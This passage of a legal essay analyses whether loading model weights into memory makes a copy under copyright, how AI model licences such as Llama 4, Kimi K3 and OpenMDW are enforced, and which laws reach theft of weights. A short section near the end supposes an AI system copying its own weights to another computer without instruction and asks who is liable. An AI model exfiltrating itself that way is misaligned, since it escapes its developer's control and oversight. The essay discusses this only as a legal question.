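The closest precedent for a model licence is the Ninth Circuit's *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), which concerned the online game World of Warcraft. MDY sold about 120,000 licences for Glider, a program that automatically played the game's early levels. Blizzard's terms of use forbade such programs. Glider did not copy or alter the game, but both sides agreed that a player's computer copies the game into RAM during play. The trial judge held that players who used Glider infringed Blizzard's copyright and that MDY was liable for their infringement.

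The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling. The players were licensees, so section 117(a) did not excuse the copy in RAM. The claim therefore depended on whether the ban on bots was a condition or a promise. Delaware law governed the terms, and courts applying it read an ambiguous term as a promise where they can, because enforcing a condition may make someone lose all their rights. Blizzard had headed the relevant section "Limitations on Your Use of the Service", but nothing in it made a player's permission depend on obeying those limitations.

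Better drafting would probably not have saved the claim, because the judges also required a connection, or nexus, between the broken condition and one of the owner's exclusive rights. They borrowed an example from *Storage Technology*, in which a licence lets someone make one copy of a book but forbids them to read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but reading those pages would only break the contract, because copyright does not cover reading. The judges were specifically concerned with RAM copies. If a breach became infringement merely because the computer was copying the program at the time, a software owner could turn "any disfavored conduct during software use" into infringement.

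A developer can therefore prove that loaded weights are a copy and still lose. A limit on how many machines may load the model would easily pass the nexus test because it restricts the number of copies, but a ban on using the model for propaganda would fail.

It is harder to tell whether violating a ban on commercial use infringes copyright or only breaches the contract. A company that sells a model's answers loads the same file in the same way as a student, which makes the ban look like a rule about conduct rather than copying. But copyright owners routinely permit copying for one purpose and charge for it for another, and the judges suggested in a footnote that a licensee who stops paying may infringe by continuing to use the work. A developer that sells a commercial licence could argue that the company is copying without paying. That argument seems strong enough to win if the licence permits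 reproduction only for research, and weaker if it permits reproduction generally and then adds a promise not to sell the results.

If the test's outcome depends so much on phrasing, it may not restrain developers much. Rub (2022) criticises the test in *Against Copyright Customization* for lacking "normative teeth".

The Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), which applied Ninth Circuit law, is a helpful precedent for developers who give AI models away. Robert Jacobsen managed a project that gave away software for programming model trains. Its licence let anyone copy, modify and distribute the files "provided that" they marked their changes and met certain other terms. Jacobsen accused a competitor of using the files in a commercial product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or any description of the changes. The trial judge thought this was at most a breach of contract.

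The Federal Circuit held that the terms were conditions. The licence described itself as stating "the conditions under which a Package may be copied", and under California law the words "provided that" usually create a condition. The court also rejected the argument that an owner who charges nothing has no economic interest to protect, because free distribution can build a market or a reputation and bring in improvements from strangers. But Jacobsen's opponent admitted copying, modifying and distributing files, so the connection to an exclusive right was obvious. The connection is less obvious for a company that only serves a model's answers, because it does not distribute the model's files and any copying or modifying happens on its own machines.

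EU law may be less strict about that connection. In *IT Development v Free Mobile* (2019), the Court of Justice held that breaking a licence term about the owner's intellectual property rights counts as infringement under the EU's enforcement directive, regardless of how national law classifies the claim. But the term in that case forbade changes to source code, and the Court did not say how it would treat a ban on harassing people.

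### What current licences say

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) covers "trained model weights". It lets people use, reproduce, distribute and modify them under "intellectual property or other rights owned by Meta", without specifying those rights. Users "must" also follow Meta's acceptable use policy, but the licence does not make permission conditional on compliance, and a court following *MDY* would probably treat most of the policy as promises.

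Two other terms limit the permission directly. If a company's products already had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out, it is "not authorized to exercise any of the rights" until Meta grants it a separate licence. And under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, "are not being granted" to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies based there. A Berlin company that loads such a model on its own servers therefore has no licence for it. Meta could argue, without first showing a breach, that the company reproduced the weights without permission, and the company would need one of the European exceptions.

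Meta can also turn a broken promise into infringement by terminating the licence, which it may do for any breach. The user then has to delete the model and stop using it. If the user loads the weights again, it has no permission to copy them for any purpose, so the nexus problem does not arise. Keeping an existing copy is not reproduction, however. If the weights were already in accelerator memory when Meta terminated the licence, the server might run for weeks without a restart and make no new copy. The user would be breaking its promise to delete the model, but Meta might have to wait for a reload before it could sue for infringement.

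Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) permit broad use of a model but restrict users' behaviour. Henderson and Lemley quote the licence for Stable Diffusion 2, which forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" or to spread false information in order to harm people. Blizzard's terms in *MDY* similarly forbade players to disrupt each other's games, and the judges used harassing messages as an example of conduct that might break a contract but would not infringe copyright. A person who makes a defamatory picture with Stable Diffusion loads the same weights as someone who makes a harmless one, so these restrictions are probably covenants for copyright purposes, even if the licence calls them conditions.

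The *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model, starts with the standard MIT permission. That permission is "subject to the following conditions", but the only condition listed is to keep the copyright and permission notices. After the warranty disclaimer, Moonshot added a requirement that a company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue "shall prominently display" the name Kimi K2. Moonshot kept this wording for Kimi K2.5 and changed only the name. Because the requirement is outside the list of conditions, a court that resolves doubts in favour of covenants would probably read it as a promise.

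Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a new licence, which it no longer calls a modified MIT licence, as Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* makes permission to copy, run and deploy the "Software", defined to include the weights, "in each case subject to the following conditions". The display requirement is now one of these conditions. Another requires businesses that sell access to models as a service to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose, if they and their affiliates have revenue above $20 million over any 12 months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

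The requirement for a separate agreement gives Moonshot a stronger copyright claim than any term in the K2 licence. The requirement is plainly a condition, and if Moonshot charges for the agreement, it comes close to the exception for payment. Moonshot must still show that loading the weights into memory makes a copy, because listing "run" among the permitted acts does not create an exclusive right to run software. The display requirement supports a weaker claim. It resembles the attribution terms in *Jacobsen*, but displaying a name on a customer's screen has little to do with copying weights into a processor.

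OpenMDW, which the Linux Foundation wrote specifically for models, takes the opposite approach. The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 in May, and Nvidia agreed to use it for several families of open models. In August, the foundation applied to the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, for approval. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), the application, reprints the licence, which lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" under any copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. People who distribute the materials have to keep the licence and notices with them, but someone who only loads a model has almost no conditions to breach.

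One exception is that anyone who sues, claiming that the materials infringe a patent or copyright, loses all rights under the licence unless the other side sued first. A publisher that used such a model and then sued the developer over books the model had memorised would no longer have permission to load it.

Another passage in OpenMDW makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights. If clearing those rights were a condition of the licence, a person who loaded a model containing a memorised novel might infringe the developer's copyright as well as the novelist's. In the discussion of the application, Shuji (2026) wrote that the passage was more naturally read as not imposing a condition, but that the concern that it did was not unreasonable, and suggested a sentence to remove the doubt.

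Another participant asked what the licence could grant if models have no copyright. The lawyer Pamela Chestek (2026) replied that nobody yet knows which legal regime, if any, protects models, and that this was no reason to reject the licence. She is surely right about OpenMDW, because a developer that places almost no restrictions on users loses little if it turns out to have no rights in the model. The K3 licence depends much more on Moonshot having rights in the model that it can withhold.

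These arguments have so far taken place mostly outside court. In July 2025, for example, Stef asked an open-source mailing list about Kimi K2's display clause, which some people considered incompatible with the definition of open source (*A new kind of badgeware license?*). Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no developer had sought damages or an injunction for breach of its model terms, even though people were openly using image generators to make intimate pictures of others without their consent. In one such case, the San Francisco City Attorney, rather than the models' developers, sued the owners of the websites involved. No court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on a developer's lawsuit over the terms of an open-weight licence.

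### Models with a label and no licence

Many developers attach only the name of a licence to a model. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced 28,724 chains in which a dataset, a model trained on it and an application using that model all carried a permissive licence label (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). They searched each repository for the licence text and a copyright notice. Of the 4,077 models, 95.8 per cent lacked the full text, and only 3.2 per cent had both the text and a notice. Of the applications, which came from GitHub, 74.2 per cent had both. Even when a model came with everything required, only 5.75 per cent of applications preserved its notice.

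The audit covers only models whose developers declare their training data. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that these make up 7.1 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The rest are less well documented and may well be worse.

Jewitt and colleagues argue that without the licence text, reuse may fall outside the licence, leaving users with no permission. This seems too pessimistic for someone who only loads a model. Under US law, an owner can give non-exclusive permission informally, and a developer who labelled its own model "MIT" would struggle to convince a court that nobody was allowed to run it. The missing text is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to enforce the licence's conditions, because it has to prove what they were. It is also a problem for a user if whoever uploaded the model did not own the rights.

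The MIT licence requires its notice to appear in "all copies or substantial portions" of the software. Loading a model puts the weights in accelerator memory but leaves the licence file on the disk. If the weights in memory are a copy, then on a literal reading nearly everyone who runs an MIT-licensed model breaks the licence's main condition. No sensible court would accept this reading. Judge Ellis held that a licence cannot change what "copy" means in the Copyright Act, and by the same logic the Act need not determine what the word means in a licence.

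### What a copyright claim adds

The Ninth Circuit listed several reasons why an owner would rather sue for infringement than for breach of contract. Contract damages generally cover only the loss the breach caused. If the model was free, that loss may be close to nothing, although a developer that sells a commercial licence can claim the unpaid fee. A copyright owner who sues for infringement can recover its own loss and the infringer's profits, or choose statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work. Courts can also award legal fees, seize infringing articles and order infringers to stop.

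Statutory damages for copying a model are limited because the Act allows one award per work, however many times the defendant copied it. A provider that loaded one model a thousand times would owe at most $150,000 in statutory damages. The developer would usually recover more by claiming a large provider's profits, if it could show how much of them came from the infringement.

A US developer generally has to register its work before it can sue, and registering late limits these remedies further. Section 412 of the Copyright Act rules out statutory damages and legal fees for infringement that began before registration, unless the owner registered within three months of first publishing the work. This bar would probably still apply if the defendant reloaded the weights after registration, because in *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008) the Ninth Circuit treated a defendant's repeated infringements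 of the same kind as one that began with the first. A reload could thus give the developer a new three-year period in which to sue, but not statutory damages. Foreign developers can often sue without registering, but section 412 applies to them too.

Injunctions have also become harder to obtain. Jacobsen wanted his claim treated as a copyright claim partly because the Ninth Circuit then presumed that infringement caused irreparable harm, which made an early injunction much easier to get. That court abandoned the presumption in 2011, so a developer now has to prove irreparable harm whether the claim is for copyright infringement or breach of contract.

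### People who never agreed to the terms

Copyright's other advantage is that it binds people who never agreed to the licence. Suppose a company accepts Meta's terms, downloads Llama 4 and passes the file to a second company without the licence. Meta treats anyone who uses the model as having agreed to its terms, but use is weak evidence of agreement to terms the user never saw. Henderson and Lemley write that terms of use can bind at most the people who deal with the developer. Under copyright, the second company would need Meta's permission to run the model even if it had agreed to nothing, but only if the weights are protected and loading them makes a copy.

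Even a contract that someone accepted may be unenforceable. Section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides, or pre-empts, state-law rights that are equivalent to the exclusive rights of copyright. Henderson and Lemley warn that courts in some parts of the country will not enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright does not protect. They expect developers' state-law claims to be weaker because developers probably own no copyright in their weights. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), for instance, the Second Circuit held that a website that did not own the copyright in song lyrics could not use its terms of service to stop Google copying them, because its claim amounted to one for reproduction.

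The standard reply comes from *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 Seventh Circuit decision. A copyright is "a right against the world", while a contract generally affects only its parties, so a promise is not equivalent to a copyright even if it covers the same act. Courts that follow *ProCD* would probably enforce a model licence against someone who clicked "I Accept". The reply is less convincing when the developer claims that everyone who obtains or uses the file has accepted the licence, because the contract then works much like a right against the world.

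Whether loading makes a copy also affects pre-emption, which partly offsets the effect on infringement. If loading is reproduction, a promise not to load the model for commercial purposes looks equivalent to the reproduction right, and a court that follows the Second Circuit may hold the promise pre-empted. If loading is not reproduction, the developer loses its infringement claim, but the promise is easier to enforce as a contract because it concerns an act that copyright does not restrict. The developer is worst off if loading counts as copying but the weights are unprotected, because it then has no copyright claim and its contract claim faces a strong pre-emption defence. Promises about other conduct, such as displaying a name or not harassing people, are less likely to be pre-empted in either case.

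Henderson and Lemley do not regret this weakness much. They think private terms discourage honest research and competition, and would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. California's AI Transparency Act combines contract and legislation. A provider must require licensees by contract to keep its system capable of marking AI-generated content, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed that capability. The licensee must then stop using the system. That duty comes from the statute, so it does not depend on whether anyone owns the weights or whether loading them into memory makes a copy.

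### Who makes the copy on rented processors

Many companies run models on a cloud provider's machines. If a customer loads a model without permission, the developer may prefer to sue the provider, which is easier to find and has more money.

US courts generally hold someone directly liable for copying only if that person's own voluntary act caused the copy, which lawyers call the volition rule. In *Cartoon Network*, Cablevision itself filled the buffers, but the Second Circuit held that the customer who pressed the record button, not Cablevision, made the lasting copy on the hard disk. The court compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers operate its photocopier.

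A customer who rents a bare machine, uploads a model file and types the command to start it makes the copy, even though the provider's equipment holds it, just as a person who uses someone else's photocopier makes the photocopies. If the provider instead keeps a model loaded and sells its answers, the provider made the copy before the customer asked anything, and the customer's question doesn't copy the weights.

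Services that load a model only when a request arrives are harder to classify. The customer's request automatically triggers the loading, as a subscriber's request triggered recording on Cablevision's system. But the customer asked for an answer, and may not know or care whether the weights were already in memory. The provider chose the model, stored the file and wrote the rule that loads it. A court would do better to treat the provider as the one who made the copy, although the provider could make a respectable argument from *Cartoon Network* that the customer made it.

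The K3 licence makes a similar distinction, excluding "mere relaying of requests to models hosted by others" from its definition of selling a model as a service. When Willison wrote about the release, the marketplace OpenRouter was already offering K3 from seven providers. If OpenRouter only passes requests along, the providers that load the weights are the ones that need an agreement.

A provider that did not make the copy might still be liable for helping its customer make it, but the Supreme Court considerably narrowed this liability in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that record companies had won $1 billion from Cox, an internet provider that kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that they were downloading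 music illegally. The Court threw out the finding of contributory infringement, which is liability for intentionally contributing to someone else's infringement. It held that a provider is liable on this basis only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, and that knowing particular customers infringe is not enough.

Suppose Moonshot writes to a cloud company that one of the company's customers is selling access to K3 without the required agreement. Before *Cox*, the cloud company would have had good reason to investigate, because continuing to supply processors after the letter might have made it liable. That risk is now much lower, because rented processors have many lawful uses and the company has not encouraged the unlicensed use. The risk would be higher if the company had advertised its machines as a way to run K3 without Moonshot's agreement.

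Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting contributory liability to these two situations. She thought earlier cases had left room for others, such as aiding and abetting. Only one other justice joined her opinion, so a developer cannot rely on it much.

Vicarious liability remains available and does not require knowledge of the infringement. It applies to someone who profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the appeal court had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review the point. A developer would have difficulty showing that a cloud company profits directly from infringement unless the company took a share of the customer's sales. A company that charges by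 the hour earns more the longer a customer keeps the weights loaded, but it would earn the same from a lawful customer. Confidential computing would weaken the claim further, because the provider could not see what the customer was running and so could not easily supervise it.

Both kinds of secondary liability require somebody to have infringed directly. MDY was not liable for copyright infringement because its customers had not infringed. A cloud company can use the same defence if its customer broke only a covenant or if the loaded weights do not count as a copy. After *Cox*, a developer's best claim against a host is usually that the host itself loaded the model.

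## What the answer means for stolen weights

A thief has no licence, so any copy the thief makes is unauthorised, and a developer who sues does not have to argue about conditions and covenants. The law separates the theft of weights, which engineers call exfiltration, into getting access to the weights, moving them to new storage, and later running them. Copyright is mainly useful against the last two. Several other laws apply whether or not anyone made a copy in the copyright sense.

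### What the copy in memory adds

Stealing weights normally leaves a file on a disk that the thief controls. That file counts as fixed under every view in this dispute, including Perzanowski's. The developer can therefore sue over the file without showing that anybody ever ran the model, provided that copyright protects the weights. If it doesn't, the developer has no copyright claim over either the file or the copy in memory.

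The memory copy matters more when someone runs the weights without keeping a file, by reading them from another person's storage straight into accelerator memory. In the United States, the result would depend on how long the weights stayed in memory. Six hours would satisfy both Ellis and Walker, while two seconds might not. EU and UK law would treat the copy as a reproduction in either case, and their exception for temporary copies would rarely apply because it requires a lawful use.

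The answer also matters for a defendant who took no part in the theft. Suppose a company rents a server on which someone else has already stored stolen weights, and starts the model. The company did not make the file, so loading the weights into memory is the only thing it did that could count as copying.

The third situation concerns borders, because US copyright law generally covers only copying in the United States. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), the Seventh Circuit refused Motorola copyright damages for foreign sales of radios containing its stolen code, because Motorola had not proved that Hytera's engineers took the code from a server in Illinois rather than one in Malaysia. If someone keeps stolen weights on a disk in Malaysia and loads them over a network into processors in Virginia, the weights in memory there may be the only ones in the United States. If those do not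 count as a copy, the developer has no US reproduction to sue over, even though the model runs in Virginia.

### What a criminal copyright case would require

Copyright infringement is a crime in the United States only if it is wilful and meets one of three conditions. The first is that the infringer acts for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The second, which requires no such motive, is that the infringer makes or distributes more than $1,000 worth of copies. The third is that the infringer puts a work on a public network while its owner is preparing it for commercial distribution.

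The $1,000 offence was a response to *U.S. v. LaMacchia*, a 1994 case about a student who ran an electronic bulletin board where people exchanged commercial software for free. Criminal copyright law then covered only people who sought a personal benefit. The indictment did not allege that he had, so prosecutors charged him with wire fraud. He objected that they were using the wire fraud statute to enforce copyright, and the judge dismissed the case. In 1997, Congress created the new offence to cover infringement without personal benefit.

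Someone who sells a stolen model's answers has an obvious commercial purpose, but a person who copies weights out of curiosity, or to give them away, is harder to prosecute. The retail value of weights that the developer doesn't sell is difficult to establish, and a developer that keeps its weights closed is not preparing to distribute copies of them. Prosecutors might try to reach the $1,000 threshold by counting every reload as another copy, but Senator Hatch objected to that kind of repeated counting.

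Wilfulness is probably the larger obstacle to prosecution. Most courts require proof that the defendant knew he was infringing. Doubt about whether copyright protects weights therefore makes it harder to prove both that they are protected and that the defendant did not honestly believe otherwise. He could cite Henderson and Lemley to support that belief. In a civil case, the developer has to prove only the first of these points.

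Under UK law, a business that keeps stolen weights on a disk in order to run them might commit an offence before it loads them. It is an offence to possess an infringing copy in the course of a business with a view to infringing copyright, if the person knows or has reason to believe that the copy is infringing. Loading a protected work counts as reproduction, so planning to run the weights could mean planning to infringe.

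### Why transmitted weights are probably not stolen goods

Judging by its name, the National Stolen Property Act seems a simpler charge. The Act makes it a crime to move goods worth $5,000 or more across state or national borders while knowing they are stolen. Some prosecutors used it against copyright infringers before 1985, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Interstate Transportation Of Stolen Property*.

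The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Dowling v. United States* (1985). Paul Dowling and a partner made records of unreleased Elvis Presley performances without paying the owners of the songs, and Dowling mailed several hundred packages a week. The government argued that the records counted as stolen because they contained songs he had no right to use, though it did not suggest that he had stolen the records or the materials in them. Justice Blackmun answered that the Act requires somebody to have physically taken the goods that are later transported. An infringer does not take physical control of a copyright, and the owner can still use it.

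The Second Circuit extended this reasoning to computer code in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012). Sergey Aleynikov was a programmer at Goldman Sachs, where he worked on a system that trades securities in fractions of a second. On his last day in June 2009, he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of its source code to a server in Germany. He was leaving for a start-up that wanted to build its own system. He later downloaded the code at home and took some of it to Chicago on a laptop and a flash drive. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

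The appeal court reversed the conviction. Chief Judge Jacobs wrote that Aleynikov had taken purely intangible property, and that storing it later on a physical device did not turn it into a stolen good. He relied partly on a Seventh Circuit case in which the court described the codes that truckers used to collect money transfers as "simply sequences of digits". The same description fits model weights. A person who transmits weights out of a developer's network probably does not violate this Act, however much they are worth and even if he keeps a durable copy on his own disk.

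The result may be different if someone takes a physical object containing the weights. In *Aleynikov*, the Second Circuit left open whether taking a disc or thumb drive that contained the code would be enough for a conviction. In *United States v. Agrawal*, the court later upheld the conviction of a bank employee who had printed his employer's trading code and carried the pages home.

### Code on a server as a tangible reproduction

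New York then prosecuted Aleynikov for the same upload under a 1967 state law. The law forbids making "a tangible reproduction or representation" of secret scientific material with the intent to appropriate its use. The legislature wanted to cover someone who photographs a secret document but leaves the original in place, since that person has not stolen the document.

A jury convicted Aleynikov again, but the trial judge set the verdict aside because Aleynikov had never put the code on paper or any other medium outside a computer or thumb drive. An intermediate court restored the verdict, and the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, unanimously agreed in *People v. Aleynikov* (2018). Judge Fahey explained that the reproduction has to be tangible, but the code itself does not. Witnesses had testified that a stored file takes up physical space on a hard drive. Fahey also rejected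 the argument that "tangible" means touchable, because that meaning fits ink on paper no better than it fits a stored file.

The federal and state rulings are compatible because the federal court asked whether what Aleynikov took was a physical good, while the state court asked whether he made a physical copy. US copyright law draws the same distinction between a work, which is intangible, and a copy, which is a material object.

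It is unclear whether the state ruling covers weights held only in working memory. Fahey wrote that "tangible" adds only "a modest element", that the copy must be physical rather than mental. Electrical charges in a memory chip are physical too, as Ellis had reasoned about RAM in 1994, and the New York law sets no minimum duration. But the evidence and reasoning in the case all concerned hard drives. Fahey also quoted an earlier New York case, *People v. Kent*, in which the court had stressed an image's "permanent placement" on a drive and the defendant's ability to return to it. The prosecution seems to have the better argument for weights that stay loaded for hours, though courts usually read criminal statutes narrowly.

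Intent could be harder to prove. The defendant must mean to control the material permanently, or in a way that captures most of its economic value. Aleynikov conceded that he intended to keep the code, but someone who ran a model for one night and saved nothing would not concede that. Prosecutors would also have to show that weights are "secret scientific material". Aleynikov did not dispute that the trading code was.

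### Trade secrets and economic espionage

The federal jury had also convicted Aleynikov under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes stealing trade secrets a crime. At the time, section 1832 of the Act covered only secrets related to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. Goldman Sachs did not intend to sell or license its trading system, so the Second Circuit reversed this conviction too. Judge Calabresi agreed reluctantly and hoped Congress would return to the issue. Gruenstein (2013) recalls that commentators feared the decision would severely limit prosecutions.

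Congress amended the section in December 2012 to cover products and services used in, or intended for use in, interstate or foreign commerce. A developer that keeps its weights secret and sells access to the model is providing a service, so the gap that freed Aleynikov should not protect someone who steals those weights. Section 1831, which covers thefts meant to benefit a foreign government or its agents, never had the product requirement. It allows up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 under section 1832.

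Neither section requires a copy in the copyright sense. Both prohibit downloading, uploading or transmitting a secret, and receiving or possessing one knowing it was stolen. A person who knowingly holds stolen weights in accelerator memory could therefore be guilty of possessing them even if the weights never stay there long enough to be fixed. The prosecution must still prove intent. Under section 1832, the defendant must have intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and must have intended or known that the offense would harm the owner.

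A developer whose closed weights have left its control can bring its own civil claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and this is probably its best one. It has to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret and that they have economic value because others do not have them. It does not have to show that the weights have an author. The Act prohibits both acquiring a secret by improper means and using it. Running a model is a natural example of using its weights, so a court would not need to consider how long they stayed in memory.

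A federal trade secret claim also has practical advantages. Section 301 of the Copyright Act pre-empts only state law, so it does not affect this claim. The trade secret statute can also reach conduct abroad if someone in the United States committed an act in furtherance of the theft, and in *Hytera* the Seventh Circuit allowed Motorola to recover for foreign sales on this basis. Knowledge also matters more than it does in contributory copyright infringement after *Cox*. If a cloud company itself sells a stolen model's answers without knowing of the theft, a convincing letter from the developer may turn its continued use into misappropriation.

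### Access to the developer's computers

Computer misuse law applies mainly to the start of the theft. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Reading the information is enough, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the intruder made a copy.

This statute clearly covers an outsider who breaks into a developer's systems, but it may not cover an engineer who steals weights she needs for her job. Prosecutors also charged Aleynikov under it, but the trial judge dismissed the charge because Goldman Sachs, his employer, had authorised him to use its computer, and taking information for a forbidden purpose did not make that access unauthorised. The Supreme Court adopted a similar view in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts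 of a computer that are off limits to him, not by misusing information he was entitled to see.

The offence of unauthorised access also does not cover running the stolen weights on the thief's own machine, because that does not involve accessing the developer's computer again. A developer who wants to stop the weights from being run will need to use trade secret law, copyright or a court order against whoever holds the file.

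### Weights that have become public

Trade secret protection weakens if stolen weights become widely available, because they may no longer be secret. Meta faced this problem in March 2023, when someone posted the weights of its first Llama language model on a public file-sharing network. Meta had been giving them to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. It sent copyright takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face, which host software and models. In response to one notice, GitHub removed a program that downloaded the weights.

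These notices are weak evidence that copyright protects weights. A site that hosts users' material can avoid some liability by removing it promptly after a notice, so it has good reason to comply without investigating ownership. The user can object, and the site may then restore the material unless the claimant sues. No court ruled on Meta's claim to own a copyright in LLaMA's weights.

A Chinese court has protected a model on grounds other than copyright. On 31 March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, in a dispute over a model that turns faces into cartoon characters. The National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court protected the model's structure and parameters under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law.

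Douyin had trained the model on artists' hand-drawn characters and matching data from real people, and it launched the effect in June 2020. Seven weeks later, a company called Yiruike released a similar effect in its own app. The National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) translates an official summary of the court's reasoning. The court found the two models' structure and parameters highly similar. It also considered whether Yiruike had probably had access to Douyin's model and whether Yiruike could prove that it had developed its own. It concluded that Yiruike had very probably used Douyin's structure and parameters directly, and that this was unfair because Yiruike saved the cost of the drawings and the training.

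The claim rested on Douyin's investment and on harm to its competitive position, so the court did not have to decide whether the parameters had an author or whether loading them made a copy. The ruling is therefore useful to a developer whose weights are recognisable in a rival's product, but it would help much less against someone who runs them privately and does not compete with anyone.

The ruling has some official backing. The Supreme People's Court included it among its typical cases in September 2025, and in 2026 the Beijing court presented it as a case that filled a regulatory gap, according to China Daily. Xu (2025) writes in *The Evolving China's Judicial Practice in Anti-Unfair Competition* that the ruling established that model structures and parameters can be protected. But the protection depends on a general clause about business ethics, which leaves judges considerable discretion.

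### Export controls

Export law depends on whether something has left the country or reached a foreign person. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, created a category for the weights of advanced closed models. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the category covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, and exporting their weights required a licence for every destination unless an exception applied.

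That control, part of the AI Diffusion Rule, is no longer in place. The government never enforced the rule and said in May 2025 that it would withdraw it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the regulations that implemented it, effective 19 November 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No published US rule now appears to single out model weights.

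The November rule regulates computing power instead. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that ran a model for such a company could break this rule whether or not the model was stolen.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could receive its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as the first time the department had treated remote access to a model as an export. In three earlier advisory opinions, the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give it explicit power over remote access. The American Bazaar's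 *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions by 1 July.

Export law applies more easily to stolen weights than to remote access, because a thief who sends weights abroad transfers a file. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* draws a similar contrast between hosted models and software that people can download and copy. But the June letter probably would not have bound a thief, because it was addressed to Anthropic. The general rules, which restrict sending unpublished technology and software to certain countries and military users, could still apply. Prosecutors would first have to show that weights count as technology or software under those rules. Mayer Brown points out that the law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use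 some other item, and that the letter did not identify such an item.

### If an AI system moved its own weights

No court appears to have considered who makes the copy when an AI system transfers its own weights to another computer. The system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. If a person told it to make the transfer, that person would have made the copy, using the system as a tool.

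If nobody told the system to copy the weights, the US volition rule makes it hard to identify anyone as the copier. The closest candidate is the company operating the system, but that may well be the developer, which cannot infringe its own copyright. A novelist whose book the weights contain could still accuse the developer of copying the book onto the new machine. The developer would answer that it did not choose to make the copy, but this defense would be weaker if the developer knew the system was likely to behave this way and let it continue.

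The owner of the receiving computer did not choose to make the first copy either. The owner's position changes if they discover the weights and start the model again, because they have then loaded the weights themselves. This is one of the few situations in which the copy in memory might be the only one that any person deliberately made.

Criminal law would be similarly hard to apply. The Economic Espionage Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act both punish people who act knowingly or intentionally, so an accident nobody expected might not be a crime. If someone later kept the weights, knowing the developer had not agreed to the transfer, prosecutors would still have to show that somebody had stolen them or taken them without authorisation.

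### Three examples

Suppose an engineer in California uploads her employer's closed weights to a server she rents, planning to offer them to a competitor. The police find the file before anybody runs it. Whether weights in memory count as a copy doesn't matter here, because the server's disk holds a durable copy. The natural charge is under the Economic Espionage Act, since she intended to benefit someone else at her employer's expense. A computer misuse charge would probably fail if her job gave her access to the weights, and *Aleynikov* would block a charge of transporting stolen goods.

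In another hypothetical case, a company in Virginia knows that a server in Malaysia holds stolen weights. It streams them to its own processors one layer at a time for an overnight job and saves nothing. Each layer stays in memory for a fraction of a second, and the company's host memory never holds a complete set. On Walker's reasoning, the company probably makes no copy in the United States, but it would make one if it kept the whole model loaded until morning. The developer's trade secret claim is equally good either way, because the company used the weights and knew they were stolen. The same job in Frankfurt would involve reproduction under EU law even if the company streamed the layers, as long as the layers in memory at any one time contained a protected part of the work.

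Suppose a thief publishes a model's weights and thousands of people download them. A year later, a small business that had nothing to do with the theft downloads a copy and starts selling the model's answers. The weights are probably no longer secret, and the business has not entered the developer's computers or agreed to a contract. In the United States, that leaves the developer with copyright. If copyright protects the weights, the developer can sue over the copy on the business's disk; otherwise, it may have no claim against the business. A developer suing a direct competitor in China would have a better chance, because the Beijing court based its reasoning on Yiruike's use of another company's investment, not on whether the model was still secret.
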